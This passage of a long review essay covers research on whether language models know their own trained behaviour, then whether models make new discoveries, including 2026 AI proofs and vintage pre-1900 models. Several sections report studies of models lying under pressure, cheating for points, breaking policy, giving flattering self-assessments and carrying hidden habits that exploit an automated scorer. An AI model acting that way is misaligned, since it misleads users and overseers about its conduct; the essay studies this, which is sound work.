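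The models could sometimes explain a simpler task, sorting numbers into increasing order, but that rule is an obvious guess. The researchers found the same problem in a task where the model had to look up two numbers and add them. After training, the models often stated this rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before.

Practice in written reasoning didn't help gpt-oss-20b report the rules of the board game. After reinforcement learning that let it reason freely before each move, it played well but still wrote that it didn't know the rules. However, the training was very narrow, and the long chess training damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, so some of the failure may be a side effect of the method.

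A reader's comment on the study suggests why models can report risky choices more easily than the rules of Hot Square Capture, an invented game. Risk-takers are a familiar kind of person, so a model trained to choose gambles can learn to do so by becoming more like one, and a risk-taker would also describe himself that way. No familiar kind of person knows the rules of an invented game, so the model may learn the moves without changing how it describes itself.

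### Following a rule without listing it

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes from which Agarwal had removed these ingredients. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for leaving them out. Neither kind of training included an explicit rule. The table shows the results for 100 new dishes.

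| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits all five from its own ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Includes at least one in a traditional chef's version | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Number of the five that it lists as ones it avoids | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The untrained model had no such rule to report, so the drop in the last row isn't a loss of self-knowledge. Its score of 0.48 shows only that it sometimes named these ingredients when asked what it would leave out. The second row suggests that the score fell because the trained models had become less likely to write "garlic" at all, even when describing someone else's cooking. A model can't list garlic as something it avoids without writing the word. Reinforcement did more damage than imitation because its reward depended only on the absence of five ingredients, while the imitated recipes still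 contained a lot of ordinary cooking.

Agarwal also asked the model which ingredients it would personally use. Its answers matched what it later put in or left out 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent for predictions based only on each ingredient's usual rate and 83.8 per cent for the best probe of the network's internal activity. Agarwal concludes that the model has access to its constraints but fails to list them on request.

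That may give the model too much credit, because listing the ingredients for a dish is much like writing the recipe. The model could do well by behaving as usual, without knowing that it follows any rule. In a further run, Agarwal added 20 examples that answered questions about what the model avoids by naming the five ingredients, but the model's score for listing them did not improve.

### What a model would do, and what any AI would do

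These experiments concern behaviour that researchers had just taught. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict behaviour that comes from their ordinary training. It used six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last three both with and without written reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. Nine evaluations covered behaviours such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points and breaking company policy.

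One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, with a separate rate for each school or university subject, from algebra to philosophy. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions ranked the subjects in exactly the right order. Models often predicted the same rate for every subject, which scores 0. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would never give in.

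The table gives the average correlations over all the evaluations.

| What the model had in front of it | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

The right-hand column weakens the case for reading the +0.24 in the left-hand column as modest self-knowledge. A model that correctly predicts that it gives in more often on philosophy than on algebra could know this about itself, or it could know that AI assistants in general do this and assume that it does too. Asking about AI agents in general, with the same test questions in view, distinguishes these possibilities. Anything the model knows specifically about itself should make its answers about itself more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within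 the margin of error.

A model asked about AI in general might imagine what it would do itself and report that, in which case both answers in this comparison would rest on self-knowledge. The original wording encouraged this, because it described the situation to "you" even in questions about other systems. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the text in the third person. When the model was shown the exact test questions, the correlations on this smaller set of tests were +0.37 for answers about itself and +0.38 for answers about a typical AI.

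Another comparison addresses the loophole more directly. If a model's answers drew on knowledge of itself, they should match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of +0.35.

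The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that the answers became more flattering. When the models had only a description of the situation, their estimates of their own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. For knowledge tests, where a high score reflects well on the model, naming the model raised the estimated score.

Neither written reasoning nor greater size changed the result. The three leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Where reasoning improved their predictions, it also improved their answers about AI in general.

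The result is more informative for some behaviours than others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that random noise in the measurements allows. For the knowledge tests the answer is about 0.04, because all the models find the same subjects hard, so a model had almost nothing to know about itself in particular. For some tests in which the model acted as an airline's agent it was about 0.97.

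In these airline tests, models that saw the test material did somewhat better when asked about themselves. They scored +0.11 against −0.09 on breaking policy, and +0.22 against +0.02 on handing customers over to a human. One would expect self-knowledge to show here, but each figure rests on only seven kinds of situation per model, too few to tell a small advantage from chance. The safest models also never misbehaved in several evaluations, so there was no misbehavior to predict.

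### Training a model on its own record

Perhaps models lack this knowledge only because nothing in their training requires it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each of four models on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions about its behaviour. They then tested how well each model could predict, for 40 new categories of question, how much more often it agreed that it would do something when agreeing meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This difference varies a good deal between models.

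The correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma 4 and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the training also changed how the models behaved. Llama changed most, so its new description partly fitted the model as it was before training. Measuring the behaviour again and repeating the training would cause further changes, so the description would become accurate only if the changes got smaller with each round.

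Gemma's score of 0.76 before any such training is surprising in a study that otherwise found little self-knowledge. Two of the other models also scored well above zero. The prompts included sample questions, so these models may have predicted their own answers to the samples and estimated a rate from those.

Predicting its own next answer and describing its general behaviour seem to be separate skills for a model. In another experiment the researchers trained models to predict properties of their next answer, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, while its ability to describe its general behaviour hardly changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network already computes its next answer during a forward pass, so training only has to connect that answer to a report. But no single pass contains a count of how the model behaves across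 hundreds of situations.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of models with known habits, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single add-on that made any of these models describe its habit. They tested it on models with habits it had not been trained on. Without the add-on, Qwen3 models of all sizes described their habits less than 10 per cent of the time. With it, the smallest did so 38 per cent of the time and one with 14 billion weights did so 77 per cent of the time.

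The weights therefore hold usable information about a habit even when the model does not mention it. It is less clear that the model is reporting on itself, since the add-on might work like a probe that produces sentences. The reports also have gaps. One model had learned 52 habits that all served to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system. It reported 16 of them with the add-on and 2 without it, but never stated the aim that connected them. That aim is the kind of higher-level knowledge that critics say networks lack. The omission may come from the add-on's training, since it was trained to describe only one habit per model.

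Reports can also get the details wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that models with this kind of help often name the right behaviour but invent a condition for it, such as the user greeting them in Spanish.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In all the experiments described so far, a person could have worked out what the training examples taught by reading them. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is an exception. The researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

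The student can therefore state a preference that no sentence in its training data expresses, but it need not have found a message in the numbers. One hypothesis is that the network's representations overlap, so that making certain digits more likely also makes "cat" more likely. The student would then have the preference, and could name it, without any information about where it came from.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was fragile. It depended on the size of the add-on that the researchers trained. A preference for cats passed on best with a small add-on and a preference for eagles with a larger one, while a preference for dolphins never passed on. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also required the same opening instruction in training and testing. After training with Qwen's standard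 instruction, one student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, up from about 9 per cent before training. Without that instruction, the figure was 13 per cent.

The title is broader than the experiments. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues could test only open models.

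### What a correct report draws on

General knowledge about AI assistants best explains how models describe their everyday behaviour. But it can't explain why a model trained on insecure code calls its code insecure, because a typical assistant's code is supposed to be secure. It can't explain the random preferences either.

A network's reports that it has traits such as recklessness most likely come from an existing internal feature that affects both its behaviour and how it describes itself, as sceptics on forums had argued. The success of a single steering vector supports this explanation. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and that removing one direction from the network's activity did not affect reports about the other trait. If the network used a general ability to inspect itself for both reports, there should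 have been more overlap.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead interprets the same findings as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests only that the mechanism behind these findings may be related to the one models use to detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activity.

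Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Atkinson and colleagues call a report introspective if it is accurate and has the same cause as the behaviour it describes. A feature that makes a model both take risks and call itself "risk-seeking" could meet that standard without the model examining anything. They cite critics who think introspection also requires the model to have access to its own state that outsiders lack.

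The random preferences are harder to explain by an existing feature, because the model had to learn 500 separate numbers. It may have stored them as facts about the characters and looked them up both to choose and to report. That would still go beyond what the codebook experiment found, because a model trained only to choose could also report the preferences behind its choices.

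## Do models notice connections that nobody pointed out?

A model can often combine two facts when a question requires both, and it can sometimes report a learned preference when asked about it. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a harder problem when he asked why language models, which have memorised much of what people have written, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and infer a cure from it.

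In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, the economist Tyler Cowen recalls his quick first answer, that models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked about them. He later became less sure, and Dwarkesh Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer. Even if Cowen's first answer was right, somebody would still have to work out what to ask, which may be most of the discovery.

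### Fish oil and cold fingers

Patel's example resembles a discovery that Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made in 1986 by reading. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes, which turn white and numb. Some medical papers reported that people with the syndrome tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Other papers, on diet, reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups rarely cited each other, but Swanson connected their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In a 1989 trial, fish oil delayed attacks in people who had only Raynaud's, though not in those whose symptoms came from another disease.

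Swanson called this kind of link "undiscovered public knowledge". It has the same structure as a two-hop question, since fish oil changes the blood and the state of the blood affects the syndrome. A present-day model could probably answer "Could fish oil help people with Raynaud's?" easily, even if nobody had published the answer, because the question names both the substance and the disease, and the model can write out facts about each. But Swanson's achievement was to pick this question, when 5,000 substances and 5,000 diseases give 25 million questions of the same form, nearly all with dull answers.

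Swanson later worked with Neil Smalheiser on Arrowsmith, a program that lists the terms two sets of articles have in common. A person still chooses which sets of articles to compare and judges which shared terms matter. The fish oil example is no longer a useful test for language models, because many articles describe Swanson's discovery.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a stronger version of the complaint in a 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*. He argued that training produces excellent students, who answer the questions they are set, whereas great discoveries come from people who ask new questions and doubt what everyone else accepts. Swanson combined two sets of accepted findings without having to doubt either. Copernicus, however, had to reject a belief that almost every book in his library would have supported, and training a model to predict those books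 would do little to make it reject that belief. A model might therefore one day satisfy Patel by connecting accepted findings, but still not make the kind of discovery Wolf describes.

### A search through idle time

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests that models lack two things human researchers have. A model's weights stay frozen while people use it, so it can't learn from its own thoughts. It also computes only when someone gives it a task, whereas people keep thinking without one, and sometimes a joke or an idea comes to them about something they hadn't considered for years.

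Gwern guesses that the brain keeps combining memories in the background and lets only the interesting results into consciousness. He doesn't claim to know that this is how it works. But he points out that developers could easily build the equivalent for a language model:

1. Pick two pieces of text at random from a large store.
2. Prompt a model to look for a deep and non-obvious link between them.
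3. Prompt a model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that later rounds can combine them with other things.

Gwern thinks pairs may be enough because of the last step. If an idea needs three facts, and any two of them make something interesting enough to keep, a later round can add the third.

This would put both facts in the context, which avoids the trouble models have with combining facts without written steps. It would also come closer to noticing than answering an ordinary question does, because nobody has to know in advance which facts to connect or how, although the model is still prompted to look for a link.

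The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check every pair of items. A store of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million items make about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens of thought per pair, checking them all once would take 500 trillion tokens. Random sampling takes less computation but misses most of the pairs. Restricting the search to related subjects would reduce the computation further, but Gwern suspects that the most distant pairs may be the important ones. Extrapolating from humans, he estimates the cost at up to 20 times that of ordinary use, and calls it a "daydreaming tax" that few users would pay for an occasional insight.

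The judge in step 3 may be a bigger problem than the bill. Suppose a share r of all pairs contains a valuable link, the judge accepts a share s of the valuable ones, and it wrongly accepts a share f of the rest. Then the share of accepted links that are valuable is

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If one link in a million is good, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the good links and 1 per cent of the bad ones, only about one accepted link in 11,000 is good. For half of the accepted links to be good, the judge would have to accept fewer than one bad link in a million. No language model judges medical speculation that reliably, and a trial of each candidate would take years. Gwern relies on the fact that judging an idea is usually easier than having it, but when good ideas are rare, judging has to be much easier.

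Mathematics is different because a computer can check a finished proof. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the ones before, so almost no wrong proofs get through. A model can then try an enormous number of bad ideas without making the good one hard to find.

### What the proofs of 2026 joined

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture is about two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, they are

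determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with n rows, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of n! products (n! is 1 × 2 × ... × n). The minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible, so the work grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. Without them the shortcut fails, and the best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps. Valiant conjectured that computing the permanent takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

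Anthropic's proof shows that the number must be at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. To see why this beats every polynomial, write L for the base-2 logarithm of n and ignore c. Then n^k equals 2^(k × L), and L^(4/3) is larger than k × L once L is larger than k³. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it overtakes n^k later, once L is larger than k⁴.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the ingredients of Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof splits the problem into two cases using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory that Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s to study how many operations it takes to multiply matrices. It settles one case with an argument about rank, which measures how many rows of a table are independent of one another, and the other with diagonalization. This technique goes back to Georg Cantor in the nineteenth century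 and constructs something that differs from the first item on a list in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so that it can't be on the list. A large research programme had attacked the problem with algebraic geometry, which the proof hardly uses.

All these tools had been in print for decades, but nobody had joined them in a way that settled Valiant's question. Patel had said that models never made a new connection that led to a discovery, and this is one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two companies' proofs look similar, with a difficult "compression" step first and diagonalization at the end. Perhaps any system that searches long enough will find this route, or perhaps both models built on the same recent work.

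In the other case, the invariant subspace problem, we can see where one of the ideas came from. An operator T is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another, respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if T never moves anything out of it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has an invariant line. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but infinitely many dimensions, also has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

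On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that on 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI about hyperinvariant subspaces, and that it had its proof nine days later. A hyperinvariant subspace stays in place under T and under every operator that commutes with T, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem.

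OpenAI's construction builds the operator from blocks and keeps them apart with projections P that commute with T. A little algebra shows why that could not work for the harder problem. Because P and T commute,

T(Px) = P(Tx)

so T sends everything in the range of P back into the range of P. Each projection therefore produces an invariant subspace, which is exactly what the harder problem forbids. Claude linked copies of the same block by small perturbations instead. It took over most of a borrowed idea and replaced the one part that ruled out success.

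Go Check Yourself ran the proof through three separate checking programs, and its report, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), points out that the new operator also contradicts two 2023 preprints that argued for the opposite answer. One of the preprints was by Per Enflo, who had found some of the first counterexamples in a more general kind of space. If Claude saw these preprints in training, it did not accept their conclusion, which is modest evidence against Wolf's argument, though mathematicians had not accepted either preprint.

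### A set problem is a large hint

These proofs show that models can find connections nobody had pointed out to them. But the models were trying to settle a famous question. Valiant's conjecture specifies what a connection has to achieve, and Lean can check whether a model has achieved it. By contrast, nobody had asked Swanson to explain Raynaud's syndrome, and his search would have been much shorter if someone had.

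The models also worked out the proofs at length in writing. When a model tries a tool, writes down where it fails and tries another, its earlier results are still in its context. In the invariant subspace case, Claude even read the key source during the work. So the proofs are not evidence that a network links its facts as it learns them. They don't show whether any model linked Strassen's theory to the permanent when it learned about the theory in training.

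A published proof also omits the failed attempts, so it doesn't show whether the model saw at once that two ideas belonged together or tried thousands of combinations and kept the one that worked. The proof is equally valid either way, but the difference matters for Patel's question because his imagined person notices the connection without looking for it.

In August 2026, an unreleased Claude model produced a result that went slightly beyond its assignment. An Anthropic employee had told it to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the model failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Nobody had asked for this, but mathematicians had worked on that share for decades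 as a partial goal, so the model had moved to a related problem that was already known. By late November, Anthropic had a proof of the hypothesis itself.

Other results suggest that models can do more than select and combine existing ideas. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career. On the evening of the release, when nobody yet understood the proof, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard codes researchers in the area use. She also found the paper almost unreadable, because it was full of references to earlier work and didn't explain why that work applied. If her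 description of the proof holds up, it weakens the suspicion, raised by the experiments with City 50337, that networks can only pick out concepts they already have. The difference is that the fine-tuned models in those experiments had to answer immediately, while this one could work at length.

People outside the companies have had similar help from a publicly available model. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a fast algorithm for an old problem about connecting points in a network at the lowest total cost. Aaronson reports that they say the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual help from them, but they had chosen the problem themselves.

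### When the task is to invent a method

Progress outside mathematics has been less even. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared records of discoveries in several fields up to August. The rate of discovery had clearly risen for mathematics and software security flaws. It had not clearly risen in seven records of how efficiently programs do a fixed job, such as compressing text, playing chess or training a small image classifier, although two of these records include contributions from language models.

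One of the seven records, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since changed a great deal. The exponent is the number ω such that multiplying two n × n tables takes about n^ω steps. Decades of human work had brought the best known value down to about 2.37. Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI proved in October that 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and proved in November that nothing lower is. The change fits the pattern because this is the one record that depends on proofs.

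A computer can automatically score every attempt at the other six, so they can't be slow for lack of a reliable judge. The easy gains may be gone, or models may tend to adjust what already exists. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gives an example of the second possibility, from a task where models tried to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made only marginal improvements, mostly by cutting the training from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable introduced new ideas and got further, even though it started from a better program.

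In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that models failed to match a recent training method developed by humans. This counts against the idea that models can now solve any clearly specified problem. But the task doesn't test only insight, because a model that has a good idea for a training method must also make it work.

In mathematics, a model can write out a whole argument and have each step checked. An experiment on a training method produces a noisy number, which may be low because the idea is bad or because the model implemented it badly. This makes it easier to drop a good idea too early and safer to keep tuning a method that already works.

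### Training text that stops before the discovery

With a real discovery, it is hard to rule out that some document in the model's training data already contained the connection. Researchers can reduce this problem by training a model only on text from before a known discovery, called a vintage language model, and testing whether it can make that discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a 1911 cutoff to test whether a model could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Harel and colleagues call this kind of test an "Einstein Test".

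The 1911 version has an attractive feature. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun creeps forward by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity predicts an extra shift in each orbit of

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to 43 seconds per century. A model that derived this formula from general principles would leave little room for generous interpretation.

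The model's training text would include Einstein's 1907 paper, which proposed that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region, and his 1911 paper, which used that idea to argue that gravity bends light. It would also include the geometry he later needed, which Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published around 1900. But nothing in the text would connect Einstein's idea to that geometry. Einstein made the connection with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who pointed him to Ricci-Curbastro and Levi-Civita's work after Einstein asked for his help in 1912. A test that allows a model no hints would therefore withhold a kind of help that Einstein had.

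Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects models to fail such tests. In a 1952 letter, Einstein wrote that a theorist leaps from experience to axioms, with no logical path between them, and then uses the axioms to deduce claims that can be checked against experience. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy argues that language models can make the deductions but not the leap. The 2026 proofs are consistent with his argument, since mathematicians had already fixed the axioms. But they make the boundary between leap and deduction less clear, because a model that constructs a strange new code for a proof is also doing something that no rule of deduction prescribes.

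The network that learned Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's law didn't need the law of gravity to make its predictions. Similarly, a model wouldn't need general relativity to predict the text of 1911. If it found the theory, it would have to do so after training, by reasoning in its written steps.

### GPT-1900 and its contradictions

Michael Hla built a small version of the experiment. His GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on 22 billion tokens of old text. He then trained it further on physics writing, taught it to hold conversations, and used reinforcement learning to make it reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. His page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists evidence for the photoelectric effect, black-body radiation (the light a hot object gives off) and radioactive decay.

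The photoelectric effect is a good example of what the model had to do. Light can knock electrons out of a metal. If light is a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy, but it only frees more of them. The energy of the fastest electrons depends on the light's frequency ν:

E = h × ν − W

where W is the energy that an electron needs to escape and h is a constant. Max Planck had introduced h in 1900 to explain black-body radiation. Einstein connected the two subjects in 1905 by supposing that light itself carries energy in packets of size h × ν.

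In Hla's test, the prompt gives the model the puzzling observation, and the model has to explain why the old theory fails. That removes the part that most resembles noticing, because physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and could not be sure which ones would overturn their theories. They had some idea, though. Lord Kelvin lectured that year on two "clouds" over physics, the motion of the Earth through the ether and the way molecules share energy. A prompt that repeated only what Kelvin said would reveal less of the answer than one written by a modern author who knew it.

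The training gives the model more hints about the right answer. Suppose the model suggests once in a thousand attempts that light comes in discrete packets, and the other 999 times gives an explanation based on the ether. If the scoring favours the first answer, reinforcement learning can make it the usual one, although the model had no independent reason to prefer it. A judge in 1900 might have preferred the ether, but the judge here was a modern language model that has read a century of physics that GPT-1900 has not. Its scores may pass some of that later physics on to GPT-1900.

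The version on that page scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation at its best point, after 385 steps of reinforcement learning, and a later version did better. The score measures how well the answers satisfied an evaluation written with hindsight. It would not reflect the model noticing a true connection that Einstein did not make.

The training data also included some later text. On the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". The version that scored 0.58 appears to use that same base model, although its page describes the base as 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The physics texts had a later cutoff. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the foundation for the physics reasoning models, was trained further on physics texts from before 1905. Planck published his constant between the two cutoffs, so a model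 trained on these texts may have learned about packets of energy from them instead of inferring the idea.

Hla has since built a second line of models from a base trained only on pre-1900 text and physics texts filtered for anachronisms. If these do as well as the first line on the same prompts, the later text mattered little; otherwise, it supplied some of the first line's answers.

Hla draws a cautious conclusion from the project, and the model's small size alone would justify his caution. GPT-1900's context holds only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, including the question. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 had far more room to try ideas and abandon them. A failure by GPT-1900 is therefore weak evidence of what a strong model could do with the same knowledge.

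### More old text, and more leaks

A stronger vintage model needs more old text, and the supply is limited. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text. In *Introducing talkie*, they call it the largest vintage model they know of.

Talkie's developers also avoided one of the problems with GPT-1900. A model trained only to predict old books doesn't behave like a conversation partner, and the usual remedy, training it on modern dialogues, also teaches it modern ideas. They trained the conversational version of Talkie on pairs of instructions and responses taken from reference works of the period (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*), and used no modern chat transcripts.

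A model with a 1930 cutoff can't be tested on whether it would discover relativity or the main ideas of quantum mechanics, because they were already published, but it can be tested on later discoveries. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that decides whether any given logical statement is valid. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that there is none, by defining an imaginary computing machine and applying a form of Cantor's diagonalization to it. Talkie's training text could contain the question and Cantor's method without the answer. Turing's proof required no new experiment, so a model wouldn't need a laboratory to find it. But someone would have to keep all later descriptions of Turing's machine out of the text.

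Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. A library may list a reprint under the date of the first edition, and an old book may come with a modern introduction or footnotes. If filters missed enough later text to make up 0.01 per cent of a 260-billion-token corpus, that would be 26 million tokens, or about 200 books. Talkie and TypewriterLM, another vintage model, have both had trouble with such leaks. Small leaks matter more for famous discoveries than for obscure ones, because Einstein and Turing appear in modern introductions far more often than Swanson does.

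These results are hard to interpret because a model may succeed only because the answer leaked into its training data, or fail only because it is too weak. Larger models will help with the weakness but could make leaks a bigger problem, since they need more text and learn more from each leaked passage. Talkie's developers have announced a successor at about the level of GPT-3, which would still be far weaker than the systems that proved theorems in 2026.

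## What experiment would show that a network has this ability?

As with vintage models, a model may pass or fail a test of any of the six abilities for reasons that have little to do with the ability itself. Balesni and colleagues call such results "spurious successes" and "spurious failures". Someone who saw only their scores on questions about real people might wrongly conclude that models routinely combine facts, while someone who saw only the failures with two invented facts might wrongly conclude that they never can.

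### Other reasons for a right answer

Suppose a model learns the two invented facts from separate documents and then correctly answers "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" It can't have memorised the answer in pretraining, but there are other possible explanations for its success, and tests of the other abilities have further ones. The table gives a control for each explanation.

| Why the answer might be right | Control |
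|---|---|
| The model memorised it in pretraining | Teach the model invented facts |
| The model took a shortcut | Never put subject and answer in one document, and make all answers equally common |
| The model already had the concept and only learned a new name for it | Use an arbitrary new rule |
| The answer is true of AI systems in general | Ask about a generic AI system, and ask other models |
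| The model reasoned in writing out of the experimenter's sight | Use an open model and read every token it produces |
| The answer leaked into the training data | Keep the questions private, and test a model that never learned the facts |
| The model links whatever occurs together | Include conclusions that the facts do not support |

One further control covers several rows at once. The experimenter trains two copies of a model on the same documents, except that Russ's wife was born in Showing in one set and in a different invented city in the other. If each copy outputs the city from its own set, the answer depends on that fact. A memorised answer, general knowledge or a leak would lead both copies to the same city. The comparison does not rule out hidden reasoning, so the experimenter still has to read the output.

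Tests on real facts need more care. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the source of the scores for GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, excluded phrases like "17th US president". That phrase is so common that a network can treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson, which makes a two-hop question closer to a one-hop question. The published code also omits the dataset so that later models don't train on it.

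The existing-concept explanation is the hardest to exclude. Even the random preferences of Gregor Samsa drew on ideas the model already had, such as noise, price and preferring one thing to another. Any rule a model can put into words will have familiar parts. The control can therefore show that a model learned a new combination of those parts. People also form most of their new concepts by combining familiar ones.

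### Other reasons for a wrong answer

A model can't combine facts that it hasn't learned. In 2023 Press and colleagues therefore proposed counting only the two-hop questions for which a model has learned both facts, and called the share it still gets wrong the compositionality gap. Measuring this gap requires testing each fact separately, in the same wording that the two-hop question uses.

The prompt can affect a score as much as the model does. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 64.7 per cent of the time when it had to add two recalled numbers without written steps or worked examples, and 84.7 per cent of the time when the prompt stated the problem five times. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53.

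Trying several prompts is therefore sensible, but reporting only the best result could make a network seem to have an ability it lacks. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this by choosing each method's settings on one part of their data, then testing once on a part they had set aside.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. It may keep its score on a general knowledge test while getting worse at following instructions, and then fail a two-hop question because it no longer answers questions properly. To check for this, an experimenter can include two-hop questions about real facts that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. If it now fails those too, its failure on the invented facts is only weak evidence that it can't combine facts.

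### A real effect can be small

Suppose a researcher teaches a model invented facts and asks 200 two-fact questions, each with 20 equally likely answers. A model that guesses will get about 10 right, or 5 per cent. This model recalls each single fact 95 per cent of the time. If its lapses are independent, it knows both facts for

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

of the questions, so perfect combination would give a score of about 90 per cent. It answers 18 questions correctly, which is 9 per cent.

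To see whether this could be luck, compare the gap of 4 percentage points with the standard error, the typical distance between a guesser's score and 5 per cent:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.0154

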